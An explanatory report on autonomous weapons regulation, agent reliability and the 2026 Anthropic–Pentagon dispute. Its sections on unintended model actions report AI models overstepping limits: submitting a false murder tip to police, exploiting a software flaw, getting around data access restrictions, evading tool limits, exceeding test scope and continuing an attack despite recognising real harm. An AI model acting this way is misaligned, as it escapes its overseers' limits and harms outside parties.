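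Software updates make legal review harder. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons worked from a draft, and the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Pakistan's delegate argued that reviewing such changes matters more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind. If engineers retrain a drone's model every few weeks to keep up with new camouflage, the lawyers need a very fast form of review, or the army will be using software that nobody has reviewed.

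It may also be unclear what to review. The expert group's final report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a military network, a sensor may find a target, a computer may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and that these roles can change from one attack to the next. A sensor that is not a weapon might then need an Article 36 review because it could feed information to one. It is not clear whether the governments intended this.

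### The Red Cross's proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. In 2021 it defined them as weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because this definition covers use as well as design, the same weapon may be predictable enough to use at sea but not in a town.

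In its 2021 position, the ICRC also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, and it wanted them kept away from places where civilians are present.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC again asked for the ban on targeting people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations of the law. The weapon would have to recognise civilians and also soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, since the law protects them all.

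The paper would restrict targets to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status doesn't change with their use. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon launched while the bus was a lawful target could strike it after it had stopped being one.

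This restriction removes one kind of mistake, but a weapon that may attack only tanks can still mistake a bus for a tank.

Time limits help with that second kind, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 120 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, and a drone's software wrongly marks one in 100 of them as a target. Assume also that the errors are independent and that no tank turns up first.

| | Civilian vehicles in view | Chance of marking at least one |
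|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute search | 20 | 18% |
| Three-hour search | 360 | 97% |
| Ten-minute search in snow, where the software marks one in 10 | 20 | 88% |

The shorter search is far safer, but only if the error rate does not rise. A limit on the number of attacks is cruder but more dependable, because a drone with one warhead can attack only one vehicle, however bad its software is. Limits like these suit unpredictable software because a monitor can enforce them without having to recognise anything.

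In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object to the ICRC's ban. They argue that predictability is a matter of degree, so no obvious line separates the weapons to ban from those to allow. A highly unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm. They propose that governments instead combine the likelihood of harm with its severity and then agree on how much risk to tolerate, much as the FAA allows minor failures more often than catastrophic ones.

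Predictability is a matter of degree, as the objection says, but that doesn't defeat the ban. The word "sufficiently" already allows for degrees, and the law limits other matters of degree, such as "excessive" harm, without setting a number. The objection does show that the ICRC's definition leaves open how much prediction is enough and who decides. Blanchard and colleagues don't settle these questions either, and they recognise that it is very hard to say whose tolerance for risk should count when the weapons cross borders.

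### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The United States has a more detailed policy than most countries. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, and semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles and most target-locking drones are semi-autonomous under this definition.

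The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

Its testing requirements cover both classes. Developers must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Developers must also make it robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and test it again after changes.

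These requirements are sensible and address distribution shift more directly than the laws of war do. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It also requires testers to look for new "operating states" after a software change. This suits a program with a list of modes better than a neural network, whose behaviour may change on some images without adding a new mode.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. The exemptions are wide:

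| Kind of weapon | Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | A drone that follows the truck its pilot chose | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending a crewed ship or base against incoming weapons | A ship's gun in automatic mode | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles against objects | A gun on an uncrewed boat | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that picks its own radars | No |
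| Other autonomous weapons | A drone that searches an area for tanks | Yes |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The directive applies only to weapons, so it seems to exclude target-planning software such as Maven.

The Pentagon's directive is stricter than the laws of war in one respect, because it covers any attack that commanders did not intend, including one like the Patriot battery's on the Tornado. The laws of war mostly protect civilians and people out of the fight, so an army that accidentally shoots down its own aircraft has usually not violated them. But the directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or other countries.

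### How "predictability" went in and out of the UN draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group.

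According to a briefing by the campaign group Article 36 (2025), the draft in early 2025 included predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The December 2025 version contained none of these four words, but it did forbid using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the laws of war require. Under that version, states were also to test such weapons and limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks.

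The four words were back in the draft that governments discussed at the group's last session, which opened on August 31, 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one meeting, Russia's delegate objected that nobody had explained what the words meant or how states would apply them. The delegate offered to work on definitions, but said Russia would find it problematic even to mention the words until they were defined.

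Pakistan's delegate in effect replied that another paragraph asked people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. They can do that only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and their judgement means something only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Without traceability and explainability, investigators couldn't establish afterwards what went wrong or who was responsible.

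These definitions are close to the ones engineers use, and they address the complaint that the words have no meaning. It still isn't fully clear how to apply them, because nobody proposed a test or a rate. The chair, trying to remove vague language, also deleted the word "adequate". That may have made agreement harder, because a learned component can be adequately predictable for a particular job, but hardly any weapon is predictable without qualification.

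The group adopted its report by consensus in a session that ran into the early hours of September 5. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four words, along with references to design, development and ethics. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. It still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, because the text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

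Losing the words probably matters less than it seems to. The report is not binding, and Turkey put on record that the references to human control set no standard beyond existing law. If Pakistan's reasoning is right, a commander who must anticipate a weapon's effects needs a predictable weapon anyway. But the deleted paragraph would have been the natural place for future negotiators to add a testing standard.

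The report's definition could matter more for target-locking weapons. It depends on what a system can do, and the chair explained that the group had rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A drone able to choose its own vehicle would therefore seem to count even on a flight when the pilot chose it. In another United Nations transcript, the chair distinguishes a particular formation that people have identified from a class of objects within which the weapon chooses. A weapon sent to attack "tanks in this area" still counts as autonomous because it chooses which tanks to attack. The definition would probably cover Ukraine's middle-strike drones, if they work as its defence ministry describes.

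### No treaty mandate in November

The CCW's review conference had to decide in November 2026 what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower schedule, with the draft due by 2028.

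The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news service JURIST reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate, since the CCW decides by consensus. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

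Supporters of a treaty cite several numbers that are easy to confuse. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives two of them. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports a vote in a UN General Assembly committee.

| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | A resolution of October 29, 2026 urging the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument" |
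| 130 | A legally binding instrument in general, at some point since monitoring began |
| 98 | Supporting, or open to negotiating, a binding instrument, as campaigners counted during the November conference |
| 76 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text, as of September 4, 2026 |

The largest number is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because an instrument could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Even so, only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and nine countries abstained. The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The coalition's headline calls all 98 supporters, but JURIST reports that the count includes states that were only open to negotiating.

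### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. The legal case for relying on existing law is fairly good, because the present rules already forbid an attack if the commander can't foresee what the weapon will do to civilians or can't limit its effects, whatever technology it uses. In September the American delegate said that the United States could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but called the draft ban unclear and opposed a new prohibition on something that existing ones covered. Writing the same rule twice is also risky, because if the new wording differs slightly, a government accused of breaking the old rule can argue that the old rule must have meant something else.

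Supporters of a treaty reply that the old rules were not designed for machines that choose targets. The best version of this argument is that a commander must have reasonable expectations about an attack, but no rule sets how much testing makes an expectation reasonable. One army could test its software on 15,000 civilian vehicles and another could rely on the manufacturer's brochure, and both could say they expected the drone to hit tanks. The less anyone knew about the weapon before a wrong strike, the harder it may be to prove that the commander should have foreseen it.

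States have also added specific bans to general rules before. In 1995, the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers, even though the laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The new protocol meant states didn't have to argue over whether the general rule covered these lasers.

Civil aviation suggests that both sides are partly right. Its general rule against unacceptable hazards would not keep airliners safe without the FAA's limits on failure rates, agreed methods and independent approval. The laws of war have a similar general rule, but the weapon's own buyer conducts the review, and there is no agreement on what evidence it requires. Existing law therefore seems to set out adequately what commanders owe civilians, but to lack an adequate way of finding out whether a particular weapon lets them meet those duties.

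A treaty wouldn't fix this automatically. Even the wording that the experts dropped in September contained no failure rate or test method, and governments are unlikely to show each other where their weapons fail. Every party will also have a veto in 2028, as in November, because decisions require consensus. The CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia never joined that one.

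## How do target-locking weapons differ from agentic software?

A target-locking drone is much easier to predict than an AI agent, although people call both "autonomous". The drone's software follows one object for a few seconds and can do little except steer towards it. An agent receives a goal in words and works out its own steps, so even its developers may only find out what it did by reading the log afterwards.

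The table compares agentic software with a small attack drone whose pilot picks the target:

| | Target-locking drone | Agentic software |
|---|---|---|
| How people give the goal | A pilot marks one object in the video | A user describes a result in words |
| Range of inputs | Images from a camera, plus the drone's own speed and position | Text, images, files, web pages and replies from other programs |
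| Possible actions | Turn, climb, dive, sometimes break off | Anything its tools allow, including writing new programs |
| Length of the task | About 4 to 36 seconds | Minutes to hours, sometimes hundreds of steps |
| Re-planning | Corrects its course but keeps the same target | Can drop one plan and make another |
| Use of tools | None | Browsers, databases, payment systems, other agents |
| Human role | Chooses the target, then may lose contact | Sets the goal, may approve some steps, can usually stop it |
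| Testing | Recorded video and test flights | Sample tasks, ideally run many times each |
| Typical failure | Follows the wrong object | Misunderstands the task, or completes it in a way nobody foresaw |

### What a narrow task is worth

When a pilot marks a truck, the software has very little to interpret. The pilot may have marked the wrong truck, but the mark can mean only one thing. Instructions in words are much more open to interpretation. Suppose a plant manager tells an agent to buy a new relief valve and adds that any order over $500 needs her approval. The agent could buy the valve body and the spring in two $300 orders. Both orders comply with what she wrote, but she meant the limit to cover the whole purchase.

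A drone's speed and remaining flight time also limit what it can hit. At 100 kilometres an hour, with 20 seconds of flight left, it can't hit anything more than about 560 metres away. A commander who doesn't know which object the drone will end up following can at least find out what lies within that distance. An agent with a web browser has no such limit, because it can reach any public website and set off events there that continue after it has finished.

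The drone's mistakes are therefore easier to foresee than an agent's, though no milder. Its learned tracker may jump from a truck to a shadow. Engineers can't predict which image will cause this, but they know the drone will crash somewhere nearby. By contrast, they may not foresee what kind of mistake an agent will make.

A drone that searches an area for its own target falls between target-locking weapons and agentic software. It must handle more varied scenes and select an object, but then it can only fly there and explode. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that asks the US Congress for a law on human involvement, makes a similar distinction, arguing that autonomous weapons are not new and that the urgent change is the use of modern AI in a wider range of settings than older, more bounded systems were used in.

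The two also need different tests. Engineers can replay thousands of recorded approaches through a tracker, vary the light, speed and distance, and count how often it stays on the right object. They can't list all the tasks people might give an agent, and one success on a task doesn't show that the agent would succeed again. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends running each task repeatedly, with more runs where results vary or mistakes would be more harmful. Testers would set minimum results before they start and report consistency, rule-breaking and recovery from errors separately, since a combined score could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

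### A hundred steps at 99 percent

Long tasks are hard because errors build up. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and the steps don't affect one another, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, 100 steps all succeed only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

of the time. Small differences in the error rate matter a great deal over a long task:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
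|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This arithmetic assumes that one error ruins the task, which is often untrue. For example, a drone camera that takes 30 images a second produces 600 during a 20-second approach to a truck. If the software misplaced the truck in 1 percent of them, and each mistake were fatal, the drone would hit its target about once in 400 attempts. Real trackers do much better because the next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later and the software can correct the drone's course, so one bad image hardly matters. The attack fails when the software has drifted onto another object and can't find the truck again.

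Agents can correct themselves too. If an agent notices nine in ten of its mistakes and repeats those steps, its error rate falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 percent to about 90 percent.

That improvement depends on three conditions. The agent must be able to notice the mistake, as it can when a program it has written crashes. The second attempt must have a fair chance of going better, which it may not if the agent misunderstands the request the same way again. And the step must be reversible, which a weapon's last step never is. If ten of an agent's 100 steps can't be undone, as with sending a payment or an email, the chance of complete success falls back to about 83 percent.

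Errors can also make later errors more likely, in which case the simple arithmetic underestimates the risk of failure. If the purchasing agent misreads a valve's pressure rating early on, every comparison it makes afterwards uses the wrong rating.

There is good evidence that agents can recover from some kinds of trouble. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents' tools a one-in-five chance of failing, either by returning an error or by not responding. Most of the models completed nearly as many tasks as before. If each call to a tool failed that often, a task with ten calls would run without a fault only about 11 percent of the time, so the agents must have been working around the faults. But an error message makes a tool's failure obvious, and an agent gets no such message when it has misunderstood what the user wants.

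### The same task ten times

An agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries the same task again. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 percent.

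The agent always succeeded on 36 percent of the tasks, never on 22 percent, and sometimes on the remaining 42 percent. A developer can plan around the first two groups once testing has identified them, but nobody knows beforehand whether the next attempt at a task in the third group will work. Much of the variation in the agent's success comes from differences between tasks. In the study's other tests, the same agent succeeded in 57.6 percent of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, it would have succeeded ten times in a row on about 0.4 percent of tasks, not 36 percent.

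Randomness in choosing the next token explains only part of the inconsistency. The researchers removed it from three smaller open models, along with the numerical variation caused by processing requests in batches. Two became more consistent and the third less so. All three were still much less likely to succeed three times in a row than once. Even when an agent's model is deterministic, its surroundings can vary between runs. A window may open a moment later, for example, and the agent may then take a different path.

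Other changes had larger effects. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed in all three of three runs:

| Conditions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer's display | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Up to five retries, without an explanation of the failure | 56% | 67% | 50% |
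| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 slightly more than five retries did, so much of its apparent unreliability came from ambiguous requests. A pilot marking a truck as a target doesn't have that problem. The explanations in the last row came from a simulated user with access to the test's grading, so that result is less encouraging than it looks. In ordinary use, an agent would have to find its own mistakes or wait for a person to point them out.

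Rabanser and colleagues tested more models, from early 2024 to the middle of 2026, on two sets of tasks, one requiring research on the web and the other customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is at least predictable.

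Consistency was low for all 15 models. Over the two years, the models became far more accurate, but their overall reliability, which combined consistency with robustness and calibration, improved only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the web tasks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem. Many models also did worse when someone merely reworded the request, even though they handled broken tools well.

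Recent models did state their confidence more accurately and break the airline's rules less often. The study covers only two kinds of task, with one way of building an agent for each, and neither study includes the models released since September. The newest models may be more consistent, but we can't infer that from their higher average scores.

How much unpredictability matters depends on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, where a person can reject its bad work, yet unacceptable where nobody checks it.

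### An invented tip about a murder

On October 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models did on real websites during testing and everyday internal work. The models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around data access restrictions, and evaded limits on one of their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

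In the best-known case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted the form, claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's filter marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them more than two months later.

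The model's instructions prohibited several acts, including buying things, logging in to sites and giving out personal data. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Whoever wrote the list had tried to think of everything that could go wrong, as engineers do in a hazard analysis, but had missed form submissions.

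Engineers miss cases in conventional systems too, but a gap in the requirements for the pressure vessel's controller can only make it open or close the valve at the wrong time. An agent on the open web can take so many actions that a list of forbidden ones will probably always be incomplete. A list of permitted actions is safer. An agent that may read pages but not send anything can't submit a false tip, however it interprets its task, but it also can't do useful things like order a valve.

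Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. The same ability to try another route lets agents cope with broken tools. Developers want an agent to find a second supplier when the first has sold out, but not to find another way into a database after being denied access. Both involve going round an obstacle, and they can be told apart only by understanding what the obstacle is for.

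Anthropic has changed its training to reduce such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This second measure, like a list of permitted actions, doesn't rely on anyone predicting what the model will try.

The report is a collection of examples, so it can't show how often Claude does such things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a count for a separate British government security test. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, so a tester who had looked at only one run would probably have seen nothing wrong.

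### Cummings's case against generative AI in weapons

Mary Cummings makes the most direct argument that agents are unfit for weapons, leading up to it with an analysis of driverless-car crashes. She concludes that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and agentic AI, which uses generative AI to make plans and carry them out, are "highly unsuitable" for weapons. Such systems state false things as fact and can respond differently to the same input. She adds that they can't reason reliably about space, mathematics or everyday physics, or check whether they have done a task correctly.

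Cummings also charts AI systems by how much harm they could do and how non-deterministic they are. Generative AI in weapons sits in the corner where both are high, just beyond driverless cars and autonomous aircraft. She notes that most AI in today's weapons still follows written rules, so her warning is mainly about what armed forces might build next.

Her evidence on spatial reasoning is out of date. She writes that GPT-4 struggles when given a grid and images, and that generative AI reaches at best 53 percent accuracy on spatial tasks. The first claim rests on 2024 studies of a model that OpenAI released in 2023. For the 53 percent figure, she cites a 2023 study of text-to-image generators, which draw pictures from descriptions and don't plan routes.

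Newer models are much better at controlling robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general language models on a simulated two-armed robot with 29 joints. Each model practised each task five times, kept its own notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new rooms with different lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

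Physical robots are harder for models to operate. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models used a real two-armed robot to attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

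Cummings's claim that spatial planning is "well outside the ability" of generative AI is no longer true. Her point about mathematics is also outdated, since the model that Khaitan and colleagues tested settled nine open conjectures.

Her argument about reliability holds up better. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on another Chinese site, describes a similar contrast in September's GPT-6 Astra, which put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Someone who had seen only the first test might not have predicted the second result. Khaitan and colleagues' model was also poor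 at judging which conjectures it could settle.

Cummings gives non-determinism more weight than it deserves. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from their open models, the agents remained inconsistent, and one got worse. A fully repeatable agent would rank better on her chart, but a commander still couldn't foresee what it would do with an order it had never received.

*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) called for a moratorium on using generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon until people can model and predict its hallucinations. In 2026, Cummings argued for strict testing and against outright bans. The ban she opposed was on AI in weapons generally, which she considers impractical because the same technology runs household devices and plans routes for airliners. A person could consistently support a moratorium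 on generative AI in weapons and test ranges for other AI weapons.

### Can an agent know when to hold back?

A tracker cannot interpret most of what happens around its target. If children get out of a bus beside a targeted truck, they are only pixels outside the outline it follows. A general model given the same images might describe the scene correctly, and a commander could tell it in ordinary words to break off the attack if civilians come near. On this argument, an agent's broader abilities could make it safer, even though they also make it harder to predict.

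Several security tests in 2026 provide some evidence of this difference. Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems while attempting what they had been told were exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic reports that in some cases they tried to stop, which no tracker would do.

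The same review contains evidence against relying on it. Researchers edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 continued anyway, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. So a model can recognise a reason to stop and still continue. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but in these tests people had asked the models to attack computer systems, and a weapon's operator would also be asking for an attack.

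A language model may also be too slow. In the robot-arm tests, GPT-6 Astra chose where the gripper should go, and conventional software moved the joints. When it controlled a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds. If a model takes three seconds to judge an image, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in that time.

The idea looks more promising if the model can only cancel an attack and never start or redirect one. A needless cancellation would waste a drone, and if the model failed to notice a bus, the people beside the bus would be in the same danger as with an ordinary tracker. Engineers wouldn't have to prove much about the model, because its worst output would be a cancelled attack, which they already accept when a drone loses its target. But a commander who trusts the model to spot civilians might approve attacks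 near a market that he would otherwise have refused. When the model then missed civilians, people would die whom a simple tracker would not have put at risk.

### Giving orders to a swarm

Language models and target locks could work in the same weapon, with the model planning and a tracker flying the last few seconds. Anthropic has already tested Claude's ability to control civilian machines, specifically a robot dog and commercial drones, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). Its risk-testing team wanted to find out when Claude could operate such machines from start to finish.

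Armed forces are interested in software that can plan. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and a partner office started a contest with $100 million in prizes for software called an "orchestrator". According to NextGenDefense, it takes spoken or typed commands and coordinates fleets of drones in the air, on land and at sea. DIU wants commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language, as they do with human subordinates. This is much closer to how people instruct a software agent than to how a pilot marks a truck as a target.

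Most of what is public about the entrants comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg:

- OpenAI partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Its model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026)).
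- Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026)).
- Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026)).
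- SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly competing too, though Reuters could not verify this.

The contest was to last six months, but there seems to be no public account of how well any entry worked. Language models are already used in military planning elsewhere. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, describes them as embedded in military work in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. That doesn't mean they steer drones there. Claude, for example, reportedly suggested targets in the Maven system before anyone launched a weapon.

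Limiting a model to translation removes many of the ways an agent can surprise people, but the model can still cause harm. If a commander says "stop the trucks at the bridge", the order could mean blocking the road, firing warning shots or destroying the trucks. If the model picks the wrong meaning, it sends that meaning to every drone at once, and even trackers that work perfectly will carry out the mistake. DroneDJ (2026) reports that jamming and limited bandwidth force each drone in a swarm to operate partly on its own, so a commander who notices the mistake may be unable to recall them all.

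Engineers can guard against the model misunderstanding an order by making it fill in a fixed form with an area, a start and end time, a type of target, and whether the drones may attack or only watch. The commander reads the form before the drones take off, and a simple monitor on each drone enforces the area and the times. The model may still misunderstand the order, but its mistake appears as a wrong entry on a short form, where the commander has a reasonable chance of spotting it.

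## Are frontier AI models reliable enough to run autonomous weapons?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, are probably not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, judging by how inconsistently AI agents carry out ordinary office tasks, though there seems to be no public test of how well they choose targets. The question led to a public dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The dispute was about frontier models, not the small trackers that steer most attack drones.

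### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

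Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on February 26, 2026, that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which choose and attack targets with no person in the loop. In the same document, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy. He added that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

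He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't match the judgement of trained troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. But the Pentagon also said it didn't want the weapons Anthropic was worried about. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no wish to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement".

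If so, the restriction should have had little effect on the Pentagon. It objected anyway, partly on the principle that a company should have no say over military operations. Another possible reason is that "human involvement" can mean much less than choosing the target. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

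Software on Ukraine's middle-strike drones reportedly picks which truck to hit after an operator has chosen the area. The Pentagon could say that a human was involved, and Anthropic could reply that nobody chose the truck. Amodei had cited weapons used in Ukraine as examples of partial autonomy, but within months some of them no longer seemed to fit that description.

### The threat, the label and the lawsuits

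Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

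Anthropic did not give in. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The formal decision is dated March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

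Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two laws:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 provision against sabotage of military computer systems | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

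In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had not first given the company a chance to respond. She also held that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

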